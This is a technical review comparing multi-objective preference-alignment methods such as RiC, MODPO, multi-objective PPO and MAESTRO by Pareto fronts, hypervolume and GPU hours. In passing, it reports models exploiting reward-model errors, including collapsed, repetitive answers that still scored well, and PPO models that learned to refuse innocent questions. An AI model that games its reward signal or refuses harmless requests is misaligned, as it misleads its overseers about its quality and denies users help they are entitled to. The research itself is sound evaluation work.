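Yang and colleagues compared variants of RiC by their fronts on the assistant and summary tasks. The offline stage alone gave a considerable front, and the online rounds moved it further out. Most of that improvement came from training on new answers, and the 0.7-quantile filter added only a little. Including original data in the online rounds made no significant difference, so they call it optional, though it may keep training stable.

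The $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ mappings gave better fronts than the linear one, and their fronts were hard to tell apart. The two mappings give quite different requested scores at equal weights, so the similarity suggests that raising the requested scores above some level hardly changes the model's answers. Models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters could all follow the weights, and larger ones generally did better.

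RiC's Pareto fronts also lay outside those of MODPO and multi-objective PPO, and it used about a tenth of PPO's GPU hours. On summaries, MODPO failed to trade off the two objectives. RiC also works on images. With the offline stage alone, a version of Stable Diffusion learned to trade off an image's beauty against a smaller compressed file.

### Requests beyond the data

RiC requests more extreme scores in practice than in the worked example. To stop outliers from setting the range, Yang and colleagues draw 50,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution and use the largest and smallest, usually around 4 and −4, as the limits. If scores were normally distributed, about one answer in 32,000 would reach 4 on a given objective, or roughly five of the 160,000 examples in HH-RLHF. At equal weights, RiC requests a score of about 4 on both objectives.

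Such answers are even rarer when the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.65 between the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models on HH-RLHF prompts. If scores were normally distributed with that correlation, fewer than one answer in a million would score above 2 on both. The model therefore has to extrapolate, which it can do to some extent. Yang and colleagues found with a single reward that requesting higher scores led to higher scores, and that this could continue past the range of the data. The online rounds then add higher-scoring examples. But the range is the same for every prompt, and a harmless answer to a cooking question may score very differently from a good refusal. The reward models for this task learned from preference pairs, so their scores aren't guaranteed to share a scale across prompts.

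The developer also has to know each reward's range in advance, as Lee and colleagues note. MO-ODPO needs these bounds for rescaling, but plain DPO on stored pairs does not.

RiC does badly when two rewards tend to rise together. Yang and colleagues tried it on two preference reward models with a correlation of 0.60 and on the verbosity and complexity of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair gave a clear Pareto front. They suggest that the model learns the correlation and then follows only one of the scores. This matters little for the two preference models, because similar rewards leave little to trade off. It matters more for verbosity, measured by number of characters, and complexity, measured by reading level, because a writer can easily make a summary long and simple, even though the training data contain fewer such summaries.

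As with CPO, users could request harmful answers. Yang and colleagues suggest additional checks and filters, and Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some of the attributes.

### Scores from reward models not used in training

The most serious evidence against RiC comes from a recent study by Lee and colleagues, who trained RiC and several reinforcement learning methods on the same reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then rescored the existing answers with a different reward model for each objective. On both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, RiC's front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods, while Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead. They conclude that RiC had learned to reproduce the behavior of particular reward models rather than the qualities those models are meant to measure.

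The BeaverTails result is easier to interpret than the HH-RLHF result because, on HH-RLHF, the harmlessness model used in training gives high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the new model penalizes them. This lowers every method's scores, including RiC's, when harmlessness has a high weight.

RiC was already behind on BeaverTails before the scorer changed. Over five training runs, its average hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 6.6, compared with 8.8 for rewarded soups and 10.6 for MAESTRO. The change of scorer therefore doesn't account for all of the gap under the new reward models. Lee and colleagues' results are also less favorable to RiC than Yang and colleagues' own.

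The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because reinforcement learning also maximizes the training reward models and can exploit their errors. RiC may suffer more because it requests such high scores. A reward model probably overrates an answer that it places four standard deviations above average, and RiC learns from such answers with the inflated scores as labels. The PPO methods have a KL penalty that holds them near the supervised model, but RiC has no such penalty. Running RiC with lower requests, such as 2 instead of 4, and scoring the answers with the new reward models would be a simple test of this that needs no retraining.

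Lee and colleagues did not include a DPO-based method in this comparison. The same check would be useful for MODPO with explicit margin rewards and for MO-ODPO, because both use reward models that can be overfit. Weighted-loss DPO on human labels has no reward model to overfit.

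## How the fronts compare with those of multi-objective PPO

In theory, MODPO, staged DPO and the product of single-objective DPO models all have the same optimum as multi-objective PPO, so differences between their measured fronts come from the data, training and scoring. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO did at least as well as PPO, and an independent rerun found that it did clearly better. But the PPO runs in both comparisons probably did not reach the best results PPO can achieve, and Lee and colleagues, who have the strongest recent PPO method, did not run MODPO.

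### What a fair comparison holds constant

Each method needs the same preference data and equally good reward models. PPO maximizes the reward model's score, so a weak reward model lowers its front even if the reinforcement learning works perfectly.

The methods should also move equally far from the reference model, because any method can gain reward by moving further. In the earlier three-answer example, halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the average reward from 1.06 to 1.59 and the KL divergence from 0.3 to 1.1. If only one method used the smaller $\beta$, its front would look better for that reason alone.

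The number of weight settings affects hypervolume. Suppose the true front is a quarter circle of radius 1 and every method reaches it exactly. The table shows the hypervolume from a reference point of (0, 0).

| Weights on the first objective | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Eleven, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Five: 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 | 0.67 |
| One: 0.5 | 0.50 |

A method with five models scores about 10% lower than an equally good method with eleven. The gap shrinks to 2% if the reference point is (−1, −1). PPO and MODPO need a training run for every weight vector, so experimenters often test them with fewer weights than the other methods.

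Tuning matters more for PPO than for DPO because PPO has more settings that can go wrong. The final scores should come from a judge that no method trained on, because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. For example, RiC's front fell well behind when Lee and colleagues changed the reward models. Comparing whole fronts instead of models with the same weights avoids one problem, since equal weights can mean different trade-offs in different methods.

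### MODPO's safety tests

In their cleanest test, Zhou and colleagues replaced human judgments with known rewards. They relabeled the pairs in 10,000 BeaverTails examples using two public reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. After training on 80% of the examples, they used the same reward models to score the trained models' answers to a held-out 5%. The methods learned only from the labels, not the scores, so the reward models could serve as the ground truth.

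Zhou and colleagues trained all methods from the same Alpaca model at six weights, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. MODPO's front was at least as good as PPO's at both values. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and PPO did slightly better on harmlessness. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods got similar rewards for a given KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO had a larger lead, but this was partly because it moved a little further from the reference model.

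Zhou and colleagues suggest that PPO did well on harmlessness because a refusal is always harmless, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to discover. Helpful answers vary much more from prompt to prompt.

The two methods did not have equally good reward models, though. PPO's were linear layers on top of the reference model's internal representation, whereas MODPO took its harmlessness margin from a whole language model trained with DPO. The difference in harmlessness models may not matter much, because MODPO did equally well in the ablation with a linear-layer margin. But MODPO also learned helpfulness with the full language model, while PPO used a linear layer, and PPO trailed on helpfulness. PPO with a full-size helpfulness reward model would be a fairer baseline.

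Plotting only the checkpoints that lay on a front may also have affected the comparison. This favors a method whose scores vary more between checkpoints, since the plot keeps the results that are high by chance and drops the others.

MODPO also outperformed DPO soups and weighted-loss DPO at both values of $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues think weighted-loss DPO did worse because it learns two objectives at once from noisy labels, while MODPO learns one at a time. Another likely reason is that weighted-loss DPO averages the labelers' probabilities instead of their rewards, so it has a different optimum.

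In a second test, Zhou and colleagues trained on the original human labels at $\beta = 0.1$ and measured how often language-model judges preferred each model's answers to the Alpaca model's. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy did not allow it to rate the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts. MODPO's front was again better than PPO's. This was the better test of real preferences because the judges played no part in training, but Zhou and colleagues did not check the results with human evaluators.

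### Long-form question answering

In the experiment with questions about Wikipedia passages, Zhou and colleagues paired overall quality with relevance, factuality or completeness and trained at four weights with $\beta = 0.5$. MODPO outperformed PPO on all three pairs at similar KL divergence, and also in the two experiments with three objectives.

The lead was largest for relevance and factuality. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the discrete +1 and −1 scores for these objectives make PPO's training signal noisier. The lead was smaller for completeness, which has a continuous score.

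PPO trained directly on the two reward models that scored the results, which should have favored it. MODPO used only one of them, as its margin, and learned overall quality from preference pairs. PPO maximizes the weighted score minus a KL penalty, so if another model has a higher weighted score and no larger KL divergence, PPO has not reached its optimum. Choosing the best of several sampled answers by their scores did much better than both methods, so much higher scores were possible. The experiment suggests that MODPO is easier to train well than PPO, at least with these settings, but it does not show that MODPO would beat a PPO run that came close to its optimum.

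### RiC against PPO and rewarded soups

Yang and colleagues compared RiC with multi-objective PPO and rewarded soups on Llama 2 7B. They tested two pairs of objectives for a helpful assistant (helpfulness paired with harmlessness or humor) and two for Reddit summaries (faithfulness paired with either of two preference models). They averaged the reward models' scores over 2,000 test prompts. RiC had the best front on all four pairs, and multi-objective PPO was consistently better than rewarded soups.

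Yang and colleagues ran PPO at only five weights because it takes so much compute, but they ran RiC and the soups on the full grid in steps of 0.1. The missing weights make PPO's front look sparser but cannot explain why its points lie inside RiC's front. With three objectives, they ran PPO only once, at equal weights. RiC had the most balanced scores in that comparison, and its front was better than the soups' front.

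The methods also started from different models. PPO and the soups began from a model that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the preferred answers, whereas RiC began from the base model. On summaries, the base model was already very faithful to the original posts. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that faithfulness, and PPO could not recover it. The KL penalty probably made recovery harder by holding PPO close to the fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC did better because it kept the base model's strengths. If so, part of RiC's lead on summaries comes from the supervised stage before PPO rather than from a weakness of reinforcement learning.

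PPO was again trained on the same reward models that scored the test. RiC may have gained reward by moving further from its starting point, because it has no KL penalty, or the PPO runs may have been poor.

### An independent rerun of MODPO

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, ran MODPO alongside PPO on the harmlessness and helpfulness task with Llama 2 7B. Their method is supervised and trains a separate model for each weight vector. For each vector, it draws a line through the space of scores, starting from the ideal point, where every reward is at its maximum. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an answer on this line is four times as far below the maximum on the second objective as on the first, relative to each reward's range. ParetoHqD fine-tunes the model on the 100 high-scoring answers closest to the line. Some of the resulting models then write new answers, and a second round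 of fine-tuning uses the 50 closest of those.

| Method | Weights tested | Hypervolume | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.753 | 7% |
| RiC | 11 | 0.633 | 42% |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.507 | 14% |
| Multi-objective PPO | 5 | 0.378 | 35% |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 0.361 | 31% |
| MOD, with PPO-trained models | 11 | 0.355 | 50% |

An answer counts as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

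MODPO's hypervolume is 34% higher than PPO's with the same number of weights, which is the strongest independent evidence in MODPO's favor. RiC leads MODPO by about 25%, though perhaps 10 points of that could be due to the difference in the number of weights.

The last column makes the hypervolumes hard to interpret. RiC came second although more than 40% of its answers had collapsed, so the reward models apparently scored such answers well or penalized them little. A judge that penalized the repetition more might rank MODPO above RiC.

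The collapse probably came from supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. Gu and colleagues instead blame weighted sums, which they say make a model learn conflicting patterns. But in their results, the original Llama 2 had a collapse rate of 19%, compared with 36% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset. PPO's rate was about the same as the fine-tuned model's, and it seems to have inherited the problem because it starts from such a model. When they picked just 100 training answers for each weight vector by their weighted sum, the rate was 7%, so using weighted sums doesn't necessarily cause collapse.

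On Reddit summaries, MODPO's front covered only a small part of the range. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the objective with preference pairs dominating the training signal. A mismatch in reward scales could have the same effect. If the margin reward's scale is a tenth of what it should be, stated weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the objective with pairs act like 0.53, 0.91 and 0.99, so the models cluster near one end of the front. Rescaling the margin reward would test this explanation.

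Gu and colleagues left MODPO out of their three-objective test because they had no preference pairs for humor. MODPO needs pairs for only one objective, so they could have trained it on the helpfulness pairs and put the humor and harmlessness scores in the margin.

### Other methods under the name MODPO

Several papers that appear to compare a new method with MODPO use a different loss or only one weight setting. The clearest case is *MetaAligner*, where the method labeled "MODPO" is Controllable DPO. *MetaAligner* still compares PPO with a DPO-based method on LLaMA2-Chat-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

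| Dataset and objective | Multi-objective PPO | Controllable DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF: humor | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 33.7% | 43.4% |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 26.1% | 37.2% |
| UltraFeedback: helpfulness | 33.7% | 25.0% |

Controllable DPO was ahead of PPO on five of the seven objectives, and its average was about 5 points higher on HH-RLHF and 3 points higher on UltraFeedback. The comparison used PPO only with equal weights, which may have suited some objectives badly, and the results could differ at other weights. They are also not evidence about MODPO's margin over PPO.

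Chen and colleagues describe weighted-loss DPO as "a MODPO baseline" and call AMoPO the best of the "MODPO-style" methods. Neither method includes MODPO's margin, so RACO's lead over them does not show that it outperforms MODPO itself, the method of Zhou and colleagues.

Other papers use the right name but test the method in a limited form. *One Model for All* (2026) compares hypervolumes on HH-RLHF but trains MODPO only at equal weights, citing the computation required. In the quarter-circle example, a perfect method would have a hypervolume of 0.50 with one model and 0.74 with eleven, so this comparison would show a large gap even between equally good methods. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compares MODPO with a method that steers the model during text generation, but trains MODPO's parameters for only a single round. Agnihotri also tests one setting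 per method. These experiments can show that a new method beats MODPO at one trade-off, but not that it has a better front.

Shi and colleagues did run the actual method, with an implicit margin reward, in the comparison where it came out slightly ahead of MOD.

### MAESTRO: one PPO model for all weights

Meanwhile, PPO methods have improved. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues presented in October 2026, trains a single model that reads the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." It uses reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, but instead of sampling the weights from a fixed distribution it looks for the ones that the model handles worst:

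$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,J_i(\theta, w)\right]$$

Here $J_i(\theta,w)$ is the average reward on objective $i$ when the model receives the weights $w$, and $\alpha$ has one parameter per objective. Training repeats three steps:

1. Sample eight prompts and a weight vector for each, and have the model write answers. Score the answers on every objective.
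2. Adjust $\alpha$ so that weights with low weighted scores become more likely. This step compares each answer with the rest of the batch and does not use its raw score, so that a reward with a larger scale doesn't dominate.
3. Sample 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO on the weighted reward.

Lee and colleagues trained every method from Llama 2 7B with the same reward models and evaluated two-objective fronts at eleven weights. The table shows average hypervolumes over five training runs. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups that merges models trained on mixtures of the rewards, here 70% of one and 30% of the other.

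| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Humor and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Quality and faithfulness (Reddit summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO beats Bone Soups by several times the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.1 to 0.4. On summaries, the two perform about the same. Across the weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.02 for RiC.

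Lee and colleagues plot the fronts of multi-objective PPO with a separate model for each weight, but don't include it in the table. MAESTRO matches or exceeds these fronts. Separate models should do at least as well as a shared one if both reach their optimum, so where MAESTRO is ahead, probably either the separate runs were not fully trained or learning from neighboring weights helped the shared model.

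Lee and colleagues gave MAESTRO the same hyperparameters as the two soup methods. When they reran it against Bone Soups at three learning rates, MAESTRO had the better front at each. They left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the published code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Bone Soups was also sensitive to its mixing proportion, and its front collapsed at the value its authors recommend.

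The comparison controls KL divergence less tightly. Hypervolume measures only reward, not how far each method moved from the reference model. Lee and colleagues show that methods with the same $\beta$ are not necessarily equally free to move away from that model. If a conditioned model ignored its weights, it would in effect be trained on each of two objectives at an average weight of one half, so it would need half the $\beta$ to respond to a reward as strongly as a model trained on that reward alone. MAESTRO's front improved when they reduced the penalty in this way, but they also raised the limit on KL divergence in those runs, so part of the gain may come from the higher limit.

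The MAESTRO results do not fit well with the earlier comparisons. Yang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both found that RiC clearly outperformed PPO and rewarded soups made from PPO models. In Lee and colleagues' BeaverTails experiments, RiC was clearly behind the soups, although the model size, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models, and most of RiC's settings matched those of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used a different dataset, HH-RLHF, but the quality of the PPO training probably matters as well. MODPO's lead over PPO in Gu and colleagues' test therefore doesn't imply that it would beat the PPO models that Lee and colleagues trained. A direct comparison with MAESTRO would settle this.

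### Fixed answers and new answers

Good PPO training may have an advantage that no tuning of DPO can match, because PPO learns from answers the model generates during training. Offline methods such as DPO learn from a fixed set of answers, where the best ones may be rare.

The size of this problem depends on $\beta$. Suppose a certain kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the reference model's answers and has a reward 0.7 higher than all the others. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal model gives such answers 0.4% of the time, so their scarcity in the data hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives them 52% of the time. A dataset of 8,000 pairs sampled from the reference model would contain only about 16 such answers, and a DPO model would have to learn its most common behavior from them.

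PPO also has trouble finding these answers. With batches of 64, the model would at first produce one about every 16 batches. Once it does, PPO makes such answers more likely in later batches. Partial improvements help in the same way, because each one changes what the model samples next.

Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, since MODPO's lead over PPO was larger at $\beta = 0.5$ than at $\beta = 0.1$. Their models moved quite far from the reference model. For a baseline that picks the best of $n$ sampled answers, they chose $n$ to match MODPO's average KL divergence, using the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. At $\beta = 0.5$ this gave $n = 64$, a divergence of about 3, which means that a typical answer from the trained model is roughly 20 times less likely under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ the required $n$ was too large to be practical.

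MODPO had an advantage in the safety test that developers often lack. The same Alpaca model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned had written the dataset's answers, so the pairs covered what the model tended to write. By contrast, Llama 2 did not write the answers in HH-RLHF. If the model in training has faults of its own, such as repeating a phrase, the preference pairs may contain no examples of them, and DPO then has no signal to correct them. PPO trains on the model's own answers, but that helps only if the reward model gives the faulty ones low scores, which it evidently did not in Gu and colleagues' test.

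Both supervised methods reached better fronts after training on newly generated answers, RiC in its online rounds and ParetoHqD in its second stage. These gains may overstate the value of new data, because the extra stages also added training and the reward models that chose or labeled the new answers also scored the results.

The evidence from single-objective training is mixed. In the Llama 3 70B comparison by Wang, Dong and colleagues, neither PPO nor DPO was ahead on every benchmark, and a second round of DPO on new answers added little. Training on new pairs may also fail to match reinforcement learning when the language model cannot represent the best solution, as in the case from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

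Training on fixed data is least of a disadvantage when $\beta$ is large, the pairs come from the model being trained, and good behavior is already common in them, as with refusals. Fixed data can even be an advantage when the reward models are unreliable. For example, Lee and colleagues' PPO models learned from their reward model to refuse innocent questions. Training on human-labeled pairs avoids this problem, unless the labelers also preferred such refusals.

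A developer could use MODPO's variant with randomly labeled pairs to measure the effect of new answers directly. The variant needs only pairs of answers and reward models, so the developer could run it on stored pairs and then on pairs that the model writes during training. If the amount of training and the KL divergence were the same, any difference between the two fronts would come from the new answers. A comparison with PPO, using the same reward models, would then show how much the reinforcement learning algorithm adds.

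## Compute, storage and labelling costs

Developers can avoid most of the compute that multi-objective PPO needs by using a DPO-style loss, which reduces the compute per training run, or by sharing one model between several weight vectors, which reduces the number of runs. Published GPU hours suggest that sharing saves more compute once a developer wants more than about three trade-offs between objectives.

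### Counting runs, models and forward passes

Let $M$ be the number of objectives (written $n$ in the loss formulas) and $N$ the number of weight vectors that a developer wants to offer. With weights in steps of 0.1,

$$N = \binom{M+9}{M-1},$$

which gives the earlier counts of 11 for two objectives and 286 for four. The last column of the table counts how many times a model has to process the text to produce each new token.

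| Method | Training runs | Reward models | Models to store | Forward passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO | $N$ | $M$ | $N$ | 1 |
| MODPO | $N$ | $M-1$ | $N$ | 1 |
| Weighted-loss DPO | $N$ | 0 | $N$ | 1 |
| DPO soups | $M$ | 0 | $M$ | 1 |
| MOD with DPO models | $M$ | 0 | $M$ | $M$ |
| Weight-conditioned model, DPO on stored pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight-conditioned model, PPO or MO-ODPO | 1 | $M$ | 1 | 1 |
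| RiC | 1 | $M$ | 1 | 1 |

If MODPO's margins are implicit rewards, its $M-1$ reward models add no runs, because each is also the finished model at one extreme of the front, so it is already one of the $N$ runs. With four objectives, 66 of the 286 weight vectors put no weight on the objective that supplies the preference pairs, so the developer has to use another objective's pairs for those runs.

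| Method | 2 objectives, 11 weight vectors | 4 objectives, 286 weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO | 11 runs, 2 reward models | 286 runs, 4 reward models |
| MODPO | 11 runs, 1 reward model | 286 runs, 3 reward models |
| Weighted-loss DPO | 11 runs | 286 runs |
| DPO soups | 2 runs | 4 runs |
| MOD with DPO models | 2 runs, 2 passes per token | 4 runs, 4 passes per token |
| Weight-conditioned model, DPO on stored pairs | 1 run | 1 run |
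| Weight-conditioned model, PPO or MO-ODPO | 1 run, 2 reward models | 1 run, 4 reward models |
| RiC | 1 run, 2 reward models | 1 run, 4 reward models |

The compute needed for a run varies. RiC's single run can have three stages, and a conditioned model may need more epochs than a model trained with fixed objective weights.

### Storage and use

Most experiments train LoRA adapters, which take up much less storage than full models. With Zhou and colleagues' settings, an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has about 67 million parameters, or 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. All 286 adapters would take up 38 gigabytes, whereas 286 full models would take up almost 4 terabytes.

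MOD, the method of Shi and colleagues, needs extra forward passes for as long as the model is in use, and four objectives mean four times the computation. In Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment, one MODPO run goes through 8,000 pairs three times, with at most 256 tokens for each prompt and answer, so it processes at most about 12 million tokens. If a training step takes three times the compute of a forward pass, the run uses about as much compute as forward passes over 40 million tokens. With two objectives, MOD would use that much extra compute after about 200,000 answers of 200 tokens each. The real number of answers is probably lower, since generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

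Soups avoid this overhead because they merge the models before use. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines merging with guidance models that steer the merged model's output as it is generated. Most of the added computation comes from running the guidance models at each token, but it does not grow in proportion to the number of objectives. The method can reuse the models already trained for each objective as guidance models, whereas explicit value models require separate training.

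### Measured GPU hours

The table lists GPU hours from three papers, all for 7-billion-parameter models. Zhou and colleagues give hours per trained model, and the other two give the total for a whole front.

| Method | Zhou and colleagues, safety, per model | Zhou and colleagues, question answering, per model | Yang and colleagues, total | Lee and colleagues, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO | 13.8 | 34.0 | 1,477.1 (5 runs) | 101.9 (11 runs) |
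| MODPO | 4.0 | 9.4 | – | – |
| Rewarded soups | – | – | 622.7 | 18.5 |
| RiC | – | – | 54.0 to 153.2 | 20.1 |
| Panacea, with reinforcement learning | – | – | – | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO (one conditioned PPO model) | – | – | – | 8.95 |

MODPO took a little under 30% of PPO's time on both tasks. RiC's times cover runs with the offline stage alone up to runs with two online rounds. With both rounds, RiC took about 10% of the time of five PPO runs, the saving Yang and colleagues highlight.

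These percentages depend on how many weight vectors each study used. If Yang and colleagues had run PPO at eleven weights, RiC's share would have fallen to about 5%. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, RiC took 20% as long as eleven PPO runs, but would have taken 43% as long as five.

*MOSLIM* (2025) reports a different ranking again. Multi-objective PPO took 196 GPU hours, rewarded soups 400, RiC 300 and the paper's own method 164. The soups' total is about twice PPO's, as expected if the PPO figure covers a single weight vector and the soups needed two runs. *MOSLIM* also used reward models with 7 billion parameters, which take much more compute to run than the GPT-2-based ones that Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used for helpfulness and harmlessness.

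### Why a PPO run costs 9 hours or 295

Yang and colleagues' PPO total, divided by five, is 295 hours per run, about 32 times Lee and colleagues' 9.3. Part of the difference comes from what the totals include. Yang and colleagues' PPO and soup totals fit about 285 hours per PPO run plus 53 hours for one shared supervised stage. RiC's offline stage supports this reading, since it has the same number of training steps as the supervised stage and took 54 hours. Lee and colleagues' totals are exact multiples of 9.27 hours, so they seem to leave out the supervised stage.

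| | Zhou and colleagues, safety | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per PPO run | 13.8 | about 285 | 9.3 |
| Prompts in training | 8,000, three times | 160,000, once | 30,000, once |
| GPU | A100, 80 GB | V100, 32 GB | A100, 80 GB |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Hours per 1,000 answers | 0.58 | 1.8 | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues trained on 5.3 times as many prompts as Lee and colleagues, which leaves a factor of almost 6 unexplained. Hardware and software probably account for most of it. Yang and colleagues used an older GPU with less memory, 8-bit quantization and small batches, and small batches make text generation inefficient. RiC provides a rough check, because both groups used the same number of training steps and generated the same number of answers per online round. It took Yang and colleagues five to eight times as long, depending on whether Lee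 and colleagues ran one online round or two.

RiC took about half as much compute as one PPO run in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but more than twice as much in Lee and colleagues'. The results differ because Lee and colleagues kept RiC's number of steps but trained PPO for only one pass through a much smaller dataset.

Text generation probably takes up most of a PPO run's compute time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each of RiC's online rounds took 49.6 hours. At the speed of the offline stage, a round's 4,000 training steps would take about 11 hours, which leaves 39 hours for writing and scoring 20,000 answers, or 7 seconds per answer. At that rate, one answer for each of the 160,000 prompts would take 310 hours, more than the whole PPO run. PPO must have generated text somewhat faster, but the other steps are unlikely to have taken most of the time.

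*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also found, in a single-objective comparison, that methods that train on stored answers need less compute than PPO. They took 65 GPU hours on 100,000 samples, while PPO took 730. The paper attributes the gap to text generation and to parts of the PPO system waiting for each other, though by its own account that system was not fully optimized. Its PPO runs used more than 20 times as much compute per answer as those of Lee and colleagues. The compute ratio between PPO and DPO-style methods therefore depends partly on how efficiently each group ran PPO, so a ratio from one paper can't be applied to another.

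### Cheaper runs or fewer runs

MAESTRO keeps reinforcement learning but shares one model across all weights, so Lee and colleagues' result isolates the saving from sharing a model. MAESTRO took slightly less time than a single PPO run, and its Pareto front was at least as good as that of eleven separate runs. It samples an eighth more answers than ordinary PPO, so differences of a few percent between these figures mean little.

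Zhou and colleagues' safety figures show what each saving is worth. Suppose a conditioned model takes as long to train as one model with fixed weights, as in MAESTRO. Covering eleven weight vectors would then take:

| | One model per weight vector | One conditioned model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 152 hours | 14 hours |
| DPO-style loss | 44 hours | 4 hours |

Replacing PPO with a DPO-style loss cuts compute by a factor of about 3.5, regardless of the number of weight vectors. Training one model conditioned on the weights, instead of a separate model for each of $N$ weight vectors, cuts it by a factor of $N$. For four or more weight vectors, a single conditioned PPO run therefore takes less compute than MODPO, and this also holds at Zhou and colleagues' question-answering rates. With 286 weight vectors, MODPO would take about 1,140 hours and separate PPO runs about 3,950.

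The saving that Yang and colleagues report for RiC splits in the same way, with most of it coming from training one model instead of five. One conditioned PPO run plus the supervised stage would have taken them about 338 hours, down from the original 1,477 by a factor of 4.4. RiC took 153 hours, a further reduction by a factor of 2.2.

The 4-hour figure for conditioned DPO is the least certain, because it assumes one run of ordinary length is enough. Panacea took more than twice as long as a PPO run in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and MO-ODPO's front on summaries took several epochs to widen. Even at three times the length, conditioned DPO would take 12 hours, compared with 44 for MODPO.

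### Labels and reward models

Vu and colleagues point out that annotation cost grows in proportion to the number of objectives. Labelling 10,000 pairs on four objectives takes 40,000 judgments, or about 670 hours of work at one minute each. That is far more than the GPU hours for eleven MODPO runs. DPO-style methods do not reduce this work, because PPO's reward models learn from the same labels.

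Rating answers can take fewer judgments than comparing them. Rating four answers on four objectives takes 16 judgments and gives up to 24 labeled pairs. UltraFeedback still required about a million ratings, which was practical only because a language model gave them. Developers can also reduce the number of labels by choosing the most informative ones, as OGC-DPO does.

The published hours also leave out the time spent training reward models. Yang et al. and Lee et al. used public ones, as did Zhou et al. for most of their question-answering objectives. A developer with a new objective, such as following a company's style guide, has to collect labels and fit a reward model before running PPO, MO-ODPO or RiC. *MOSLIM* uses a single reward model with a separate output for each objective.

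Someone also has to find out which weights a user wants. In *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), users score a few example answers instead of choosing weights. The method then picks the learned utility function that best matches those scores and puts that function's index in the prompt. This requires only one language model, but the developer also has to train the set of utility functions.

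### Tuning and evaluation

A method that needs one training run can still need many runs to tune. Lee and colleagues' search over settings for MO-ODPO would take 18 runs if they tried every combination, which is more than training a separate model for each of eleven weights would take. MAESTRO needed less tuning, but its sampling distribution adds a learning rate, and Lee and colleagues set that rate higher for three objectives.

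Every method also has to be tested at the weight vectors users might request. With Yang and colleagues' 2,000 test prompts per setting, 286 settings require 572,000 answers, whether they come from one model or 286. At 7 seconds per answer, testing would take about 1,100 hours on their hardware, seven times as long as training RiC. Developers can test fewer settings, but then they have to assume that the model's behaviour changes smoothly between them, which is not guaranteed for conditioned models or soups.

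### Separate gradients for each objective

RACO and MGDA-Decoupled need a separate gradient for each objective, and how much compute this adds depends on the data. If every objective has labels on the same pairs, weighted-loss DPO can add up the losses and compute the gradient in one backward pass, while RACO and MGDA-Decoupled need $M$ backward passes, one per objective. If a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, each of their steps takes $(1+2M)/3$ times as long as a weighted-loss DPO step, which is 1.7 times for two objectives and 3 times for four. If each objective has its own pairs, weighted-loss DPO already processes them all, so separate gradients add almost no compute.

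Storing the gradients takes more memory. With the LoRA adapter described above, each gradient takes about 270 megabytes at 32 bits per number, so four fit easily on one GPU. With full fine-tuning, each would take about 27 gigabytes.

### Adding an objective or changing the base model

Adding an objective with soups or MOD requires training only one new model. MODPO needs new runs for every weight vector that includes the new objective, and a conditioned model normally needs retraining.

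Lee and colleagues found a partial exception. They trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed only the prompt to ask for humor and helpfulness. The model traced most of a front for the new pair, covering four to five times the range of the starting model with the same prompts. Only humor was new, since helpfulness was in both pairs.

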